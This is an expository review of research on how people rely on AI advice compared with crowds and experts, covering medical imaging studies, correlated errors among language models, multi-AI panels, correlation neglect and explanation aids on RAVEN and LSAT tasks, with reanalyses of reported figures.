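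AI models scored lower on other material. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3% of 327 image questions correctly, and 74.3% when it received only the text. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), the same model got about 74% of 94 cases right, while human readers averaged 56.8%. Taking the most common of many answers from one model significantly improved accuracy only for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 48.9% to 55.3%. The human average is a poor guide to how a human consensus would score on those cases, because in the quiz the average was 49.4% and the consensus scored 90.8%.

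An adviser's accuracy also depends on where people use it. When Tschandl and colleagues tested their network on photographs patients had taken of their own skin, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. Some of these photographs were of poor quality, and some showed types of lesion that were not in the network's training data.

### Which cases each adviser gets wrong

Suppose a person is right on 65 of 100 cases, and a crowd and an AI are each right on 80. If the crowd consists of similar people, its 20 errors might all fall on cases this person also gets wrong. The crowd then never contradicts the person's right answers, but it can correct only 15 of their 35 wrong ones. The person can't get above 80%, even with perfect judgement about when to follow the crowd.

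Now suppose that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The AI is right on 28 of the 35 cases that the person gets wrong, and wrong on 13 that the person gets right. Someone who always followed it would score 80%, the same as with the crowd, while someone who knew exactly when to follow it would score 93%. If people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI would add about seven percentage points to the person's accuracy and the crowd about five.

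Clinicians often misdiagnose pigmented actinic keratoses, skin patches caused by long exposure to the sun, so these lesions are a real example of a mistake that people share. The network did better, and Tschandl and colleagues found that it gave unusual weight to the skin around these lesions, which tends to be sun-damaged too. With AI support, participants gained 31.5% on this group of lesions, more than on any other. The researchers then told 189 medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the students' share of correct answers on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

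A human consensus is unlikely to help when most raters miss a clue in a lesion, because pooling their answers only makes the wrong diagnosis look better supported. Early melanomas may be such a case. In *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, PanDerm identified 69 of 89 melanomas from their first image, while human reviewers identified 29.

People and AI seem to err on partly different cases. On the 600 skin images, averaging the group's answers with the network's probabilities gave 81.0%, better than either alone, though this method combines judgements by rule and doesn't give anyone advice.

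### The same advice under two labels

The remaining difference is how people react to being told who or what the adviser is. Logg and colleagues found that people gave an estimate more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Three online experiments from 2021, with about 1,500 people in all, tested whether this depends on how hard the task is and how good the advice is.

Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. A label attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. The photographs showed between 15 and 5,000 people, and each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one.

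In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. The weight on advice was 0.108 higher with the algorithm label than with the crowd label on easy pictures, and this gap was 0.036 wider on hard pictures. In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, and participants showed a clear preference for the algorithm only on hard pictures.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the reduction was larger when they thought the advice came from an algorithm (more than 0.14) than when they thought it came from a crowd (0.11). But they gave the algorithm's good advice more weight than the crowd's, and the regression figures imply that the algorithm's bad advice still moved them slightly more than the crowd's did. Both reductions look small for advice that was wrong by a factor of two.

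In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) ran a verbal counterpart with 154 people. Each question gave three words, and the participant had to find a fourth that went with all of them. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the answer is "bow". Half of the advice pointed to the right answer, and the rest to a word that fitted only two of the three, such as "hair". Participants sometimes saw a suggested word, sometimes a probability that their own answer was right, and sometimes an offer to buy a suggestion for ten cents. Everyone read either that the advice came from an algorithm or that it was the consensus of other people who had done the task.

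People who saw advice labeled as an algorithm's changed 31% of their answers, while those who saw it labeled as a crowd's changed 18%. Yet only 66.5% of the algorithm group's final answers were right, compared with 79.7% of the crowd group's. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people follow algorithms more readily even though they do worse with them.

The counts in the paper suggest a different explanation for the gap in accuracy. The reported percentages are consistent with 86 people seeing the algorithm label and 68 seeing the crowd label, each answering 18 questions. Working backwards from the number of answers people changed gives their accuracy before they saw any advice.

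| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,548 | 1,224 |
| Right at first | 911 (59%) | 892 (73%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 171 | 109 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 52 | 26 |
| Right at the end | 1,030 (67%) | 975 (80%) |

Before receiving advice, the algorithm group was 14 points less accurate than the crowd group. Advice raised accuracy by about eight points in the algorithm group and about seven in the crowd group. So the label made almost no difference to how much people gained, and the large final gap mostly reflects who happened to be in each group.

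The same imbalance exaggerates the difference in switching, because people changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. In a regression that controls for whether the first answer was right, the odds of changing an answer were still 1.9 times as high with the algorithm label. But 260 of the 483 changes made with that label replaced one wrong answer with another.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants chose an algorithm's recommendations over a human's in 66% of cases, even though they had been told that the two were equally accurate on average. This suggests that people don't prefer algorithms only because they expect them to be more accurate. But when *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) asked 283 people whose advice they would generally prefer on ten everyday topics, they leaned towards humans on every topic except technology, and most strongly on dating. Much of the disagreement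 may arise because counting people and joining words have one right answer, while advice about a relationship usually doesn't.

### Advice labelled as an expert's

The average of other people's guesses is a weak comparison for an algorithm's advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a more authoritative human source. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

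Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but the other physicians did not. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a very large effect. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

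The researchers repeated the experiment with only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). This time neither group rated the AI's advice as worse. Among all 222 physicians, when the X-ray had no markings to explain the advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the AI label as with the radiologist label. Within each group, however, the difference was only three or four percent and not statistically significant. Radiologists were also slightly more confident in their diagnosis when they believed an AI had advised them.

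Physicians in both experiments answered only once, after seeing the advice. The first experiment therefore shows how damaging wrong advice is compared with right advice, but not compared with no advice.

Labelling advice as an AI's can also slow people's decisions without changing them. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) gave people advice on X-rays of possible fractures. In the first experiment, participants took longer to accept advice labelled as coming from an AI than advice labelled as coming from other participants, but they agreed with both equally often. The study's model of the response times suggests that people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

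People can judge written advice by its text as well as by its source label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) separates the two in an experiment on financial advice written in the styles of an AI, an expert and an online community. One group sees each piece of advice with its correct source, another sees no source, and a third sees a false one.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) also varied style and label separately. People rated the expert-style text above the AI-style text on eight of ten scales, including trust and willingness to rely on it. Adding correct labels made little difference. Even when both kinds of text were labeled as AI, people found the expert-style text more readable and less misleading. The style of long written advice may therefore matter more than its label.

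That is not true of every verbal task. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people looked for faulty reasoning in comments labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. They trusted comments labelled as human most and those labelled as AI least. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from an AI with advice from experts, and could not tell which was which. Almost 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers did not assign those beliefs, so some clinicians may have credited the answer they preferred to the expert.

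The financial experiment, the comments and the psychological advice all concern ratings. *Do as AI say* shows why ratings are a poor measure of how much people rely on advice: radiologists rated the AI's advice lower than human advice but followed it to a wrong diagnosis just as often.

### Few experiments use a real expert consensus

Most of the human advisers in these experiments were peers or mixed crowds. In the counting and word tasks, participants were told the advice came from "other people". The medical quiz is open to anyone who visits its website. Tschandl and colleagues describe the 511 people whose responses produced their frequencies as human raters and call the result crowd-based. They also pooled answers from groups of three to five of the study's own participants, so the groups mixed dermatologists with general practitioners and trainees.

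In the X-ray experiments, the expert advice was attributed to a single experienced radiologist. One doctor's opinion carries less information than the agreement of several, and it lacks the spread of votes that participants in the skin experiment could see. A physician may dismiss one colleague's diagnosis but hesitate to overrule a panel of ten. An even split among ten experts would also be useful, as a sign that the case is hard.

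*Collective human intelligence outperforms artificial intelligence in a skin lesion classification task* (2021) pooled the votes of 120 dermatologists on 30 cases with six possible diagnoses. Their collective answer was more accurate than the AI, a pair of image networks from a commercial supplier that are far behind current models. The study compared only accuracy. It did not give the dermatologists' answer to anyone as advice, so it did not measure how much another doctor would have gained from it.

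Such panels are expensive. Tschandl and colleagues note that raters, unlike software, "cannot be cloned". Even the routine practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram doubles the specialist time needed. Their own experiment used expert agreement mainly as part of the answer key. For 260 of the 1,511 test images, which showed straightforward lesions that had not been removed for laboratory tests, the correct answer was whatever the experts had agreed on. On such cases, an expert consensus would be right by definition, and an AI that disagreed would be counted as wrong.

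## Several AI advisers that agree or disagree

Consulting ten dermatologists is expensive, but anyone can ask three chatbots the same question in a few minutes. An answer that all three give seems safer to rely on than an answer from one, but how much safer depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers and three advisers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). They therefore all agree in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 93% of the time (34.3/37).

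If the second and third advisers copy the first, all three always agree and are right 70% of the time, so asking the other two adds no information.

When advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin between the two sides matters. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each vote against it divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel out, so a 2–1 or 3–2 majority provides only as much evidence as a single adviser.

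| Split among independent advisers | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, 2–1 | 63% | 70% |
| Three advisers, 3–0 | 37% | 93% |
| Five advisers, 3–2 | 44% | 70% |
| Five advisers, 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| Five advisers, 5–0 | 17% | 99% |

Across all cases, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The second and third advisers together add eight points, and the next two add only five.

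Most real advisers fall between independence and copying. Suppose three advisers, each right 70% of the time, give one shared answer in half of cases and answer independently in the other half. They are then unanimously right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343, or 52%, of cases and unanimously wrong in 16%, so a unanimous answer is right only 76% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Even a correlation of 0.25 lowers the accuracy of a unanimous answer to 82%, from 93% for independent advisers.

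### How often language models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 LLMs judge whether claims were true. They used a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

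Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. At that correlation, two models that each accept 30% of false claims would both accept 14% of them, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

Pairing models from different families barely helped. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. The share also depends on how often each model errs, and a partner that differs more may also be less accurate.

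In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas the voters in the medical quiz scattered their mistakes over different options. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Although voting can't identify which model is right, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

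Better models do not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base architecture. Agreement between two strong models is still good evidence, mainly because each is usually right. On a two-option question, two models with 95% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5 would be right about 97% of the time when they agreed, compared with 99.7% if their errors were independent.

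Some published error correlations overstate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so much of that correlation would appear even among unrelated forecasters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, because some questions are hard for every model. The baseline matters for explaining why models fail together, but whatever the cause, a shared failure misleads a user who is counting votes.

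Large panels can therefore provide much less information than their size suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Kohli that nine leading models, used as judges, provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

### How people respond to a panel

These measurements cover only the models. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested how people respond to the advice, with 348 participants in all. In the main experiment, 260 people got advice from one, three or five of the 70%-accurate decision trees, with explanations by GPT-4o. Each person did one of three tasks, predicting incomes, reoffending, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

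Three AIs helped slightly more than one on incomes and dating. Final accuracy on incomes averaged 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, but this does not show that five are worse than three, because each group had only 26 to 32 people and the gain from five AIs on dating narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

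The advisers were also far from independent, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases. On the income task, participants' final answers matched the majority of advisers in 97% of cases where the three AIs were unanimous, 73% where they split and 89% overall. These figures imply that the AIs were unanimous about two-thirds of the time, compared with 37% for independent advisers. The same calculation gives correlations between the advisers' errors of roughly 0.5 for incomes, 0.4 for reoffending and 0.3 for dating.

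The next table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's or the majority's. The first figure in each cell is how often participants switched to the advised answer, and the second is how often their final answer was right.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% / 54% | 33% / 49% | 43% / 46% |
| Three AIs, 2–1 | 44% / 51% | 28% / 47% | 35% / 48% |
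| Three AIs, 3–0 | 84% / 57% | 56% / 53% | 63% / 57% |
| Five AIs, 3–2 | 30% / 56% | 21% / 45% | 28% / 38% |
| Five AIs, 4–1 | 74% / 75% | 38% / 37% | 42% / 49% |
| Five AIs, 5–0 | 88% / 56% | 67% / 67% | 65% / 62% |

Participants often abandoned right answers when three AIs unanimously contradicted them. When the question was about an income, participants kept their right answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% when the panel was split. On the other two tasks, they kept 42% and 32% of their right answers against a unanimous panel. Participants were also much more likely to accept good advice when the panel was unanimous. When they were initially wrong about an income and the majority was right, they switched 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split.

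A single dissenter among five AIs clearly reduced how often participants switched their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. The drop on the income task was smaller and not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views to counter overreliance, but their results only partly support this. On the income task, participants with one dissenter kept more of their right answers and still accepted most of the good advice. On the reoffending task, they accepted only 35% of the good advice they needed, down from 68%, and were no better at resisting bad advice.

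Across all cases, including those where participants had agreed with the majority from the start, accuracy rose significantly on every task after advice from three AIs that split 2–1. It also rose after unanimous advice from three AIs on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task, where participants were already doing well. With five AIs, accuracy rose on every task after a 4–1 split but on none after a 3–2 split.

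Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the missing gain to confusion, and participants did become less confident after 3–2 splits on incomes and reoffending. Participants also had little to gain from the advice. They were right about 64% of the time before seeing it, and if everyone erred independently, a 3–2 majority that contradicted a participant would be right in only about 57% of cases. This can't fully explain the result, because a 2–1 majority would be just as likely to be right, and participants did benefit from 2–1 majorities.

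Participants also switched less often for a 3–2 majority than for a single AI, and less often for 4–1 than for 3–0, although the margin is the same in each pair. People may be responding to the proportion of AIs that agree rather than to the margin. This comparison is only suggestive, because equal margins are not necessarily equally strong evidence when advisers are correlated.

It is unclear how much of the switching was social conformity. When asked whether the AIs had felt pushy or pressured them, participants gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba point to links between switching and how much pressure participants felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. But only three of the 18 correlations they tested were significant, and chance would produce about one. In a second experiment, 88 people received advice from three AIs with human names,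 faces and a conversational tone. The human features changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Participants could therefore have switched mostly because they took the AIs' votes as evidence, though they had no way to tell how much the AIs' errors overlapped.

In all three tasks, people made judgements from short personal profiles of seven to eleven facts. The results may not hold for images or longer texts, where people can look at the picture again or check the argument themselves when advisers disagree.

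### When the person and the AI share evidence

The person's own first answer counts as another opinion, and an AI that relied on the same evidence can seem to confirm it without adding any information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI merely reproduces the doctor's judgement, the chance is still 6.5%, so a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will be badly overconfident.

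Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The same MIT-led group built a fuller model of it, which MIT announced on November 30, 2026. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, in which the person and the AI each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person has an amount of evidence τH and the AI has τA, and either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). Φ is the inverse of the function z from signal detection theory and converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate.

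A person who ignores the overlap completely adds the AI's evidence to their own, multiplied by their trust in the AI, β. Full trust is β = 1. Their accuracy is then:

accuracy = Φ((τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA)))

The last term under the root, 2βλτA, is the penalty for counting shared clues twice. The formula implies that the AI makes the person less accurate if λ is above 1 − β/2 and τA is below τH × (β + 2λ − 2)/β. At full trust (β = 1), this can happen only if the overlap λ is above one half.

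Suppose that a person is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its clues. The formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 76% | 76.6% |
| 77% | 76.9% |

Replacing the 59% AI with the 65% one makes the person's decisions slightly less accurate, because the better AI supplies more evidence to double-count and little that is new. The person's accuracy ends up less than one percentage point below their unaided accuracy. The formula implies that improving the AI can worsen joint decisions only while the AI holds less than half as much evidence as the person. Once the AI is about as good as the person, further improvement helps, until the AI alone outperforms the two together.

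*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's own report on the study, makes the stronger claim that even the most capable AI won't improve the accuracy of someone who doesn't realise it is telling them what they already know. In the study's model, this is strictly true only if the AI has no new clues.

Less trust reduces the double-counting, so some distrust can protect a person from a weak, redundant AI. But distrust also makes people benefit less from a strong AI. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which could improve joint decisions even if the AI became no more accurate.

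The analysis reuses data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then answered again after using either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. They were right in 51 cases that GPT-4o got wrong, and wrong in 89 that it got right. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7% alone. Joint decisions were better with the stronger AI, so the experiment does not demonstrate the harm that the model allows for.

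Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28.5% of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before an AI could do harm. Using their main method, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A second method gave 48% and 37%, so the overlap is uncertain, but both figures are well below 86%. By the main method, overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and near zero in moral reasoning.

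The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using the worker's confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with the workers' 70%, and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers gained from reading the AI's answer and judging its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

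An experiment with radiologists reading chest X-rays provides more direct evidence of double-counting. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher says that AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It helped when the AI was confident, particularly that a case was negative, and made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The researcher reports two biases: radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they didn't account for the AI having looked at the same X-ray they had.

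## The same aids on visual puzzles and verbal logic questions

An aid that helps people with pictures may not help them with text. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested similar aids on both in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Two of their three experiments used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles like those in an IQ test. Eight panels of a three-by-three grid contain shapes that change according to hidden rules, and the participant picks the missing ninth panel from eight options. The third experiment used questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for US law schools. An LSAT logic question gives a short argument and asks, for example, which unstated assumption the argument needs. Participants chose from four answers.

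The participants were university students in science and technology subjects, and they earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer. On the visual puzzles, the advice came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM released in early 2025, or from DCNet, an image network trained on RAVEN puzzles. On the LSAT questions, it came from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked hard questions so that students would have a reason to consider the advice.

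### Adding the explanation last

In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each RAVEN puzzle alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. This order separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation.

Each student did two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, Claude supplied the answer and a few lines of reasoning. In the other, DCNet supplied the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap. The researchers made the heatmap by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how much the network's score for its chosen answer changed. The colours marked the areas where covering a square changed the score most.

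Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, so the whole gain came from the answer alone. Confidence rose only after the explanation, when accuracy was no longer improving. Some of that rise might come from thinking about the same puzzle a third time. The study can't rule this out because nobody answered a third time without an explanation.

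The appendix splits 206 cases by whether the AI was right. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Cases | Right after the AI's answer | Right after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 108 | 70 (65%) | 67 (62%) |
| AI wrong | 98 | 33 (34%) | 33 (34%) |
| All | 206 | 103 (50.0%) | 100 (48.5%) |

In all 206 cases, the student's first answer differed from the AI's. The researchers were mainly interested in such disagreements, and a block ended as soon as it had produced four. The headline figures of 49.8% and 48.8% probably cover only disagreements too, because the totals are so close to them.

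If so, the 13-point gain is net of a large loss. Two different answers can't both be right, so the students' first answers could be right only in the 98 cases where the AI was wrong. An initial accuracy of 37% would mean about 76 of those first answers were right. At most 33 were still right after the students saw the AI's wrong answer. The students would then have abandoned at least 43 right answers while adopting 70 corrections. They would have taken 65% of the right advice and kept at most 43% of their own right answers. In the pooled data of *Beyond AI advice*, those rates were 34% and 80%.

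Cohen and colleagues had told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which is roughly the average of DCNet's 87.9% on RAVEN test puzzles and Claude's ten right answers out of 16. In the 206 disagreements, the AI was right only 52% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whom to believe when a person and the AI disagree, because it includes the easy cases on which they agree.

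The researchers found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but the experiment was too small to rule it out (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.86). Early on, students who began with Claude's explanations were right more often than those who began with heatmaps (43.1% against 20.0%), a difference that Cohen and colleagues treat as exploratory.

### Separate groups for each aid

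The second RAVEN experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked unaided. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with an LLM explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each option. The LSAT experiment had 80 students in four groups of 20, all with some form of AI support. Every student answered ten questions. The AI was right on six of them in each aided group, so a student who accepted all the advice would score 60%.

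Some aids have the same name in both experiments but differ in substance.

| Aid | On RAVEN | On LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| LLM explanation | Three or four lines from Claude in favour of its choice | One or two sentences from ChatGPT-5 on each option |
| Probabilities | DCNet's output scores, converted to percentages | Percentages that ChatGPT-5 gave when asked for its confidence |
| Heatmap | The image areas that most affected DCNet's score | Not used |
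| Expert explanation | Not used | Short texts based on a commercial LSAT guide |

On RAVEN, students who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy and the highest error recovery, but no aid did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. On LSAT, students who saw LLM explanations did best on both measures and rated their aid most highly.

Each group gave 200 answers, and accepting all the advice would have made 120 of them correct. The next table compares three groups with that benchmark. The last column is the number of AI errors students corrected minus the number of correct AI answers they rejected.

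| Task and aid | Accuracy | Right answers out of 200 | Compared with accepting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, LLM explanation | 57.0% | 114 | 6 fewer |
| LSAT, LLM explanation | 72.5% | 145 | 25 more |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 55.5% | 111 | 9 fewer |

Even if the LSAT students with LLM explanations accepted every right answer from the AI, they must have corrected at least 25 of its 80 wrong answers (31%). The students with LLM explanations on RAVEN and those with expert explanations on LSAT would have scored higher by always copying the AI.

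The 17-point gap between LLM and expert explanations on LSAT questions is more than three times its standard error if all answers are independent. Ten answers from one student aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

For the LSAT questions, the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery. An exact match is unlikely because accuracy uses all 200 answers in each group and recovery uses only the 80 with wrong advice, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. The group with LLM explanations clearly recovered from some errors, as its accuracy shows, but it is uncertain how reliably it beat the other groups at this.

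### The paper's first version claimed more

Cohen and colleagues first released the work in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*. That version claimed that LLM explanations suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on RAVEN. Its statistical test included a sixth condition that had no students of its own. This condition was a rule that used the AI's answer when the AI's top probability led by more than ten points, and the student's answer otherwise. The researchers calculated the rule's score from the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, so those students were counted twice in a test that assumes separate groups.

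The revised version leaves the rule out of the test and reports no significant difference (p = .055). With 20 students in a group, this is weak evidence either way, because a real advantage for probabilities could easily miss the threshold, and so could a difference produced by chance. The researchers had not calculated in advance how many students they would need.

The staged experiment does not support the original claim. Of the 98 cases in which the AI was wrong, students had 33 right before the explanation and 33 right after it. Overall, explanations did not change how often students recovered from the AI's errors, though they may have changed individual answers in both directions.

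### When explanations would overtake probabilities

Even if the RAVEN ranking is real, it depends on how often the AI is right. Students who saw probabilities recovered from more errors, while those who saw LLM explanations accepted more of the right advice. By the accuracy identity, where q is the AI's accuracy, the difference between the two groups is:

lead of probabilities = (1 − q) × extra recovery − q × extra agreement

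Here "extra recovery" is how far the probability group was ahead on recovery, and "extra agreement" is how far the explanation group was ahead on agreement with correct advice. The two groups are level when:

q / (1 − q) = extra recovery / extra agreement

With the rates that Cohen and colleagues observed, this happens when the AI is about 72% accurate. At that accuracy, it gives about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one (0.72 / 0.28), so the extra recovery must have been about 2.6 times the extra agreement. The table illustrates this ratio for 100 cases, using ten percentage points of extra agreement and 26 of extra recovery. Any other values in the same ratio would give the same crossover.

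| AI accuracy | Right answers gained from extra agreement | Right answers gained from extra recovery | Better aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 10.4 | Probabilities |
| 72% | 7.2 | 7.3 | About equal |
| 80% | 8.0 | 5.2 | LLM explanations |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.3 | LLM explanations |

In the experiment, Claude scored 62.5% on the first set of puzzles and DCNet scored 87.9% on its test set, so the two advisers fall on either side of the crossover. A designer who chose to show probabilities because they ranked first at 60% accuracy could be choosing the worse aid for a more accurate AI.

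The 72% figure is very imprecise. A recovery rate of about 50% measured on 80 answers has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, even before accounting for the answers coming from only 20 people.

### Why the rates might not stay fixed

The calculation also assumes that people would treat a better AI exactly as they treated this one. How people treat an AI depends partly on whether they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently right LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the right one and 48% for the wrong one, and the difference was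 not significant.

People who never learn the right answers might well keep the same habits when the AI improves, because they can't see the improvement. People who do learn them will probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this second situation with a simpler aid. Participants chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from a program that was right on either 65% or 90% of them. They received feedback after every mission. When the program showed in detail how it had calculated its scores, participants correctly rejected 76% of the bad advice from the less reliable version, compared with 65% from the more reliable one. With less detail, reliability made no clear difference to how often they rejected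 bad advice, and the overall effect was not significant either.

A fall of that size would hardly change the comparison when the AI is highly accurate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, losing 11 points of recovery lowers people's accuracy by only 1.1 points. A change in agreement matters far more, because each point gained or lost changes their accuracy by 0.9 points. If better AI made people who see probabilities more willing to accept right answers, their disadvantage in agreement would shrink and the crossover would move to a higher AI accuracy.

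Both rates also depend on how confident people are before they see any advice. Cohen and colleagues found a link between initial confidence and reliance on the AI. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the odds that the LLM would persuade a participant fell by about 11% for each additional ten points of initial confidence. Rates measured on deliberately hard puzzles may therefore not apply to questions that people find easier.

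### Who wrote the expert explanations

Researchers had edited or written the expert explanations that an LLM appeared to outperform on the LSAT questions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) created these explanations for an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which used 20 questions from an LSAT preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, and one of the researchers shortened those explanations to at most two sentences. For each wrong answer, the researchers wrote their own supporting argument in the same tone and at the same length.

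On the four questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, the "expert" text was therefore an argument for a wrong option, written to sound like the book. An expert who was trying to help would have pointed out the mistake. This design made sense for Bansal and colleagues, who wanted to know how people react to good explanations of an AI's answer whether or not the answer is right, but it makes the 55.5% a poor measure of how well people do with expert help.

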